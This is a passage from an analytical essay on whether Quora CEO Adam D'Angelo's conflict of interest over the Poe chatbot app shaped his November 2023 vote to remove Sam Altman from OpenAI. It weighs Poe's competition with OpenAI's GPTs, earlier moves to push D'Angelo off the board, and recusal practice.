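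Without the full report, outsiders cannot see what the witnesses said or how WilmerHale weighed it. The summary came from the committee that had commissioned the review, at a company that wanted to move past the crisis. One person WilmerHale interviewed told the Washington Post that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially, which may have discouraged some employees from criticising Altman, who was already back as chief executive.

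After the review, the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and Taylor called the conclusion unanimous. Until the new directors elected that month took their seats, the board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so D'Angelo seems to have endorsed Altman's leadership less than four months after voting to end it. He may have found the review reassuring, or decided that OpenAI could not survive another attempt to remove Altman.

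## Whether Quora's interests explain the vote

D'Angelo had a conflict of interest when he voted to remove Altman, because he ran Quora, a company that OpenAI's decisions could help or hurt. That would be true even if he never thought about Quora that week. Showing that the conflict influenced his vote takes other evidence, such as what he told colleagues, when he made up his mind, or whether he did anything that a director without a stake in Quora would not have done.

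### How Poe worked

Quora began building its chat app, Poe, in August 2022. It had first tried using language models to write answers for its main site, but the answers were not good enough, D'Angelo said in Semafor's *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo on Poe becoming the web browser for AI*. The models' real advantage was that they could reply at once and take follow-up questions, so Quora decided to build a separate app for chat. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Quora was still developing Poe. When Poe opened to the public in early 2023, it had three bots, two running on OpenAI's technology and one on Anthropic's, according to Product Hunt, a website about new products.

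Quora was a customer of OpenAI, and the more people used OpenAI's models through Poe, the more Quora paid OpenAI. D'Angelo told Semafor, "Customers pay us and then we pay the AI labs."

Quora also competed with OpenAI, because Poe and ChatGPT were both chat apps that charged about $20 a month. An early review in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, recommended Poe partly because it gave access to ChatGPT without the "at capacity" messages that kept people out of OpenAI's own app. The reviewer also liked having Anthropic's Claude in the same app. A Poe subscriber had less reason to subscribe to ChatGPT, and if they didn't, OpenAI earned a fee from Quora for the use of its models instead of a subscription.

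D'Angelo played down Quora's competition with OpenAI in a TechCrunch interview summarised in Best of AI's *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo talks about AI chatbot platform Poe*. He saw more room for collaboration than competition and called Quora a "big customer" of OpenAI. But he had told Semafor that AI labs often lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a good internet product, and that OpenAI would eventually develop that skill. He therefore expected OpenAI to become good at what Poe was selling.

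### What the GPTs changed

In April 2023 Poe began letting outsiders build chatbots on the models it carried. Later that year it introduced a scheme to pay the builders, according to VentureBeat's *Poe wants to be the app store of conversational AI*. On 6 November, ten days before the directors voted, OpenAI announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people could make by supplying instructions and files, without writing code. OpenAI also promised a store for GPTs and, later, payments to their makers.

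Until then, someone who wanted to build a bot on an OpenAI model, find an audience for it and earn money from it had a good reason to go to Poe. OpenAI was now offering or promising builders the same things, with ChatGPT's much larger audience. Poe still had a wider choice of models, since GPTs ran only on OpenAI's.

OpenAI's announcements of 6 November threatened Poe with new competition, but they also lowered what Poe paid for OpenAI's models. GPT-4 Turbo was priced much lower than GPT-4, and D'Angelo had complained that large models were very expensive to run.

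### The argument and its weak point

Altman acknowledged on 30 November 2023 that some people had raised questions about D'Angelo's conflict, without naming them. Two weeks later Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, mentioned D'Angelo and Poe in an article about technology directors with interests in rival AI companies. Meyer did not allege that Poe had influenced the vote. That accusation depends on three premises:

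1. Poe competed with OpenAI.
2. D'Angelo stood to gain from Altman's removal.
3. The prospect of that gain affected his vote.

Poe competed with OpenAI, at least for subscribers and bot makers, and D'Angelo cared about it. A journalist who met him at an AI conference earlier in 2023 called Poe his "pet project" in an article that TechYes reposted as *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023).

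It is much harder to see what he would have gained by removing Altman. As an investor in Quora, he would have profited if Poe did well. But firing Altman would not have cancelled the GPTs. For Poe to benefit, the next chief executive would have had to hold back OpenAI's consumer products, or OpenAI would have had to do so badly that users went elsewhere.

There is little sign that the directors wanted the products held back. Emmett Shear, their choice to replace Murati, wrote on X that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear was relying on what the directors had told him, but to protect Poe, they would have needed to tell their new chief executive to hold those models back.

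Trouble at OpenAI could have hurt Poe too, because Poe sold access to OpenAI's models. But Poe depended on OpenAI only partly, since by autumn 2023 it also carried models from Anthropic, Google and Meta and could have steered users to those. D'Angelo told Semafor that he expected a growing number of models rather than "one winner". A service like Poe does best when several suppliers are evenly matched, because none of them can dictate terms and users have a reason to want them all in one app. Quora might therefore have benefited if OpenAI had weakened somewhat, but it would probably have lost many of its users if OpenAI had been ruined.

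D'Angelo's conduct that weekend fits poorly with the idea that he was acting mainly to help Poe. According to Sutskever, D'Angelo did not oppose the proposed merger with Anthropic. The merger would have combined the two companies that supplied Poe's first bots, leaving Quora with less choice and less bargaining power. This evidence is modest because Sutskever did not describe what D'Angelo said in the talks.

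Poe also survived with Altman back in charge. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, later invested in Quora too. In *Investing in Quora and Poe*, the firm wrote that users had made more than a million bots on Poe, though as an investor it had reason to praise the product. D'Angelo could not have known in November 2023 that Poe would survive, and he may have feared the GPTs more than he needed to.

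### Whether Poe affected his vote

No public message or testimony shows that D'Angelo considered Poe's interests when he decided to remove Altman. The argument that he did is based on his position and the date of the GPTs announcement.

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had no stake in Quora and voted the same way, so the complaints about Altman could persuade someone with nothing to gain from Poe. A commercial motive is therefore not needed to explain D'Angelo's vote, though he may have voted for different reasons than the other three. Because the motion needed all four votes, a private motive in just one director could have decided the result.

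The timing suggests that the GPTs did not cause the whole effort to remove Altman. Sutskever already wanted him out, and D'Angelo had already asked about the OpenAI Startup Fund, before OpenAI announced them. But even if D'Angelo had shared these concerns for months, the GPTs could still have persuaded him to vote for the firing. He may also have heard about the GPTs before the public did.

It is not known when D'Angelo learned of the GPTs. If he did not know about them before the announcement, he could have been angry as a director and alarmed as the head of Quora. The directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and management would again have launched a major product without telling them. D'Angelo might not have been able to separate this grievance from his concern for Quora.

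Altman was bargaining under pressure and disliked the terms when he accepted D'Angelo on the new board, so he may have suspected D'Angelo's motives and agreed anyway. His acceptance is still sometimes taken to clear D'Angelo of voting for Quora's benefit. Altman had the most reason to resent such a vote, and he might have fought harder to keep D'Angelo off the board if he had been sure of it.

### Efforts to remove D'Angelo from the board

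Some of OpenAI's leaders were worried about Poe long before the GPTs. According to reposted news accounts of Brockman's testimony on 5 May 2026, after Poe launched he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him recuse himself from some matters. KTVU's *Live updates*, the local television station's trial log, covers Brockman's testimony that day about other people's conflicts but not this part, so his exact words are uncertain. Altman seems to have agreed, since he proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board.

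By then OpenAI had already had directors with outside interests. Meyer reports that Reid Hoffman resigned in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology. Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. Shivon Zilis, who had children with Elon Musk, left when Musk started his own AI company. Brockman testified that some directors had wanted her to leave earlier, but that he and Altman had persuaded them she could keep her two roles separate. Brockman owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras and said he had been recused from decisions about its deal with OpenAI.

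Unlike Hoffman and Zilis, D'Angelo stayed on the board, although he ran a company with a competing product. He had a better case for staying than they did, since Quora bought from OpenAI, and Altman later wrote that he had found it helpful to have a customer on the board. Even so, wanting D'Angelo to leave in spring 2023 was consistent with the other directors' departures and need not have been a pretext for removing a critic.

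Brockman testified that D'Angelo's colleagues had thought his conflict serious enough to discuss his departure months before the firing. This supports the people who suspect D'Angelo in one respect, because it means they did not invent the conflict afterward to discredit him. Brockman was hardly neutral, since D'Angelo had voted to remove him from the board, but Altman's proposal in April supports the same conclusion.

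The testimony also suggests a possible motive unrelated to the GPTs. If D'Angelo knew that Altman and Brockman wanted him gone, removing both of them from the board would have protected his own seat. The seat was useful to him. He told Semafor he had been excited to join the board in 2018 partly because it would let him "keep tabs on the world of AI", and by 2023 Quora's plans depended on where AI was heading.

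This motive requires that D'Angelo knew Altman wanted him off the board, and the evidence for that is indirect. D'Angelo's offer to leave the board, which Altman mentioned in his post of 30 November, means the two must have discussed the conflict at some point, but Altman could have done so without telling D'Angelo he wanted him out. The offer also makes D'Angelo look less determined to keep his seat, although an offer that depends on other people's agreement commits him to little. He was still on the board seven months after Altman's proposal, so either the proposal had failed or nobody had pursued it.

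### Whether he should have recused himself

Altman's post is the main public statement on how D'Angelo handled the conflict, but it gives no dates or subjects for the recusals it mentions. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of D'Angelo's recusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether he recused himself from board discussions of ChatGPT, prices for large customers or GPTs. Altman also did not say whether anyone had considered having D'Angelo recuse himself from the vote to remove Altman. Altman expected more such conflicts as OpenAI grew and proposed handling them through "full disclosure" and board decisions.

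That is close to the usual practice that Douglas Chia, a fellow at Rutgers Law School's center for corporate governance, described to Meyer. A director discloses the conflict and the board decides what to do, usually letting the director stay but step out when a matter touches the other company. Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, thought this unlikely to work for directors with rival AI businesses, because AI affects every part of a company's strategy. Charles Elson of the University of Delaware told Meyer, "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit." Minow and Elson were discussing directors of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, but their reasoning applies at least as strongly to OpenAI, which had no business apart from AI. By that reasoning, D'Angelo should have left the board when Poe launched, and a recusal in November would have come too late.

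The vote on Altman was a hard case for a director who had stayed on the board while running a competing business. The stated issue was whether the directors could believe their chief executive, and judging that is one of an independent director's main duties. The vote did not concern a contract with Quora or a product decision, but the choice of chief executive affects later decisions about products, including those that compete with Poe.

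If the directors acted by written consent, D'Angelo would have defeated the motion by withholding his signature, just as he would have by voting no. Altman would then have kept his job because one director had a conflict, even though Altman and Brockman, whose own positions were at stake, counted in full towards the total.

If the directors had held a formal meeting under the 2016 bylaws, D'Angelo could have stood aside. With the other five present, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley could still have carried the motion by three votes to two. But Altman and Brockman would have received notice of the meeting, so a vote free of D'Angelo's conflict would have meant giving up secrecy.

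If D'Angelo had resigned in April and had not been replaced, the board in November would have had five members, and the other three directors who wanted Altman out would have been a majority. This weakens the idea that Altman was fired because D'Angelo had been allowed to stay. Altman would have been safer only if someone friendly to him had filled the seat.

D'Angelo had a reasonable case for voting, but a weaker one for voting without a record of how the directors had dealt with his conflict of interest. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever could have discussed Poe with him, decided whether he should take part and written down why. It is not known whether they did. Chia warned that people who dislike a board's decision will look for directors who stood to benefit and use that to attack it. A short written record would have given the board something to cite when the questions about Poe began, though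 it would not have proved D'Angelo's motives.
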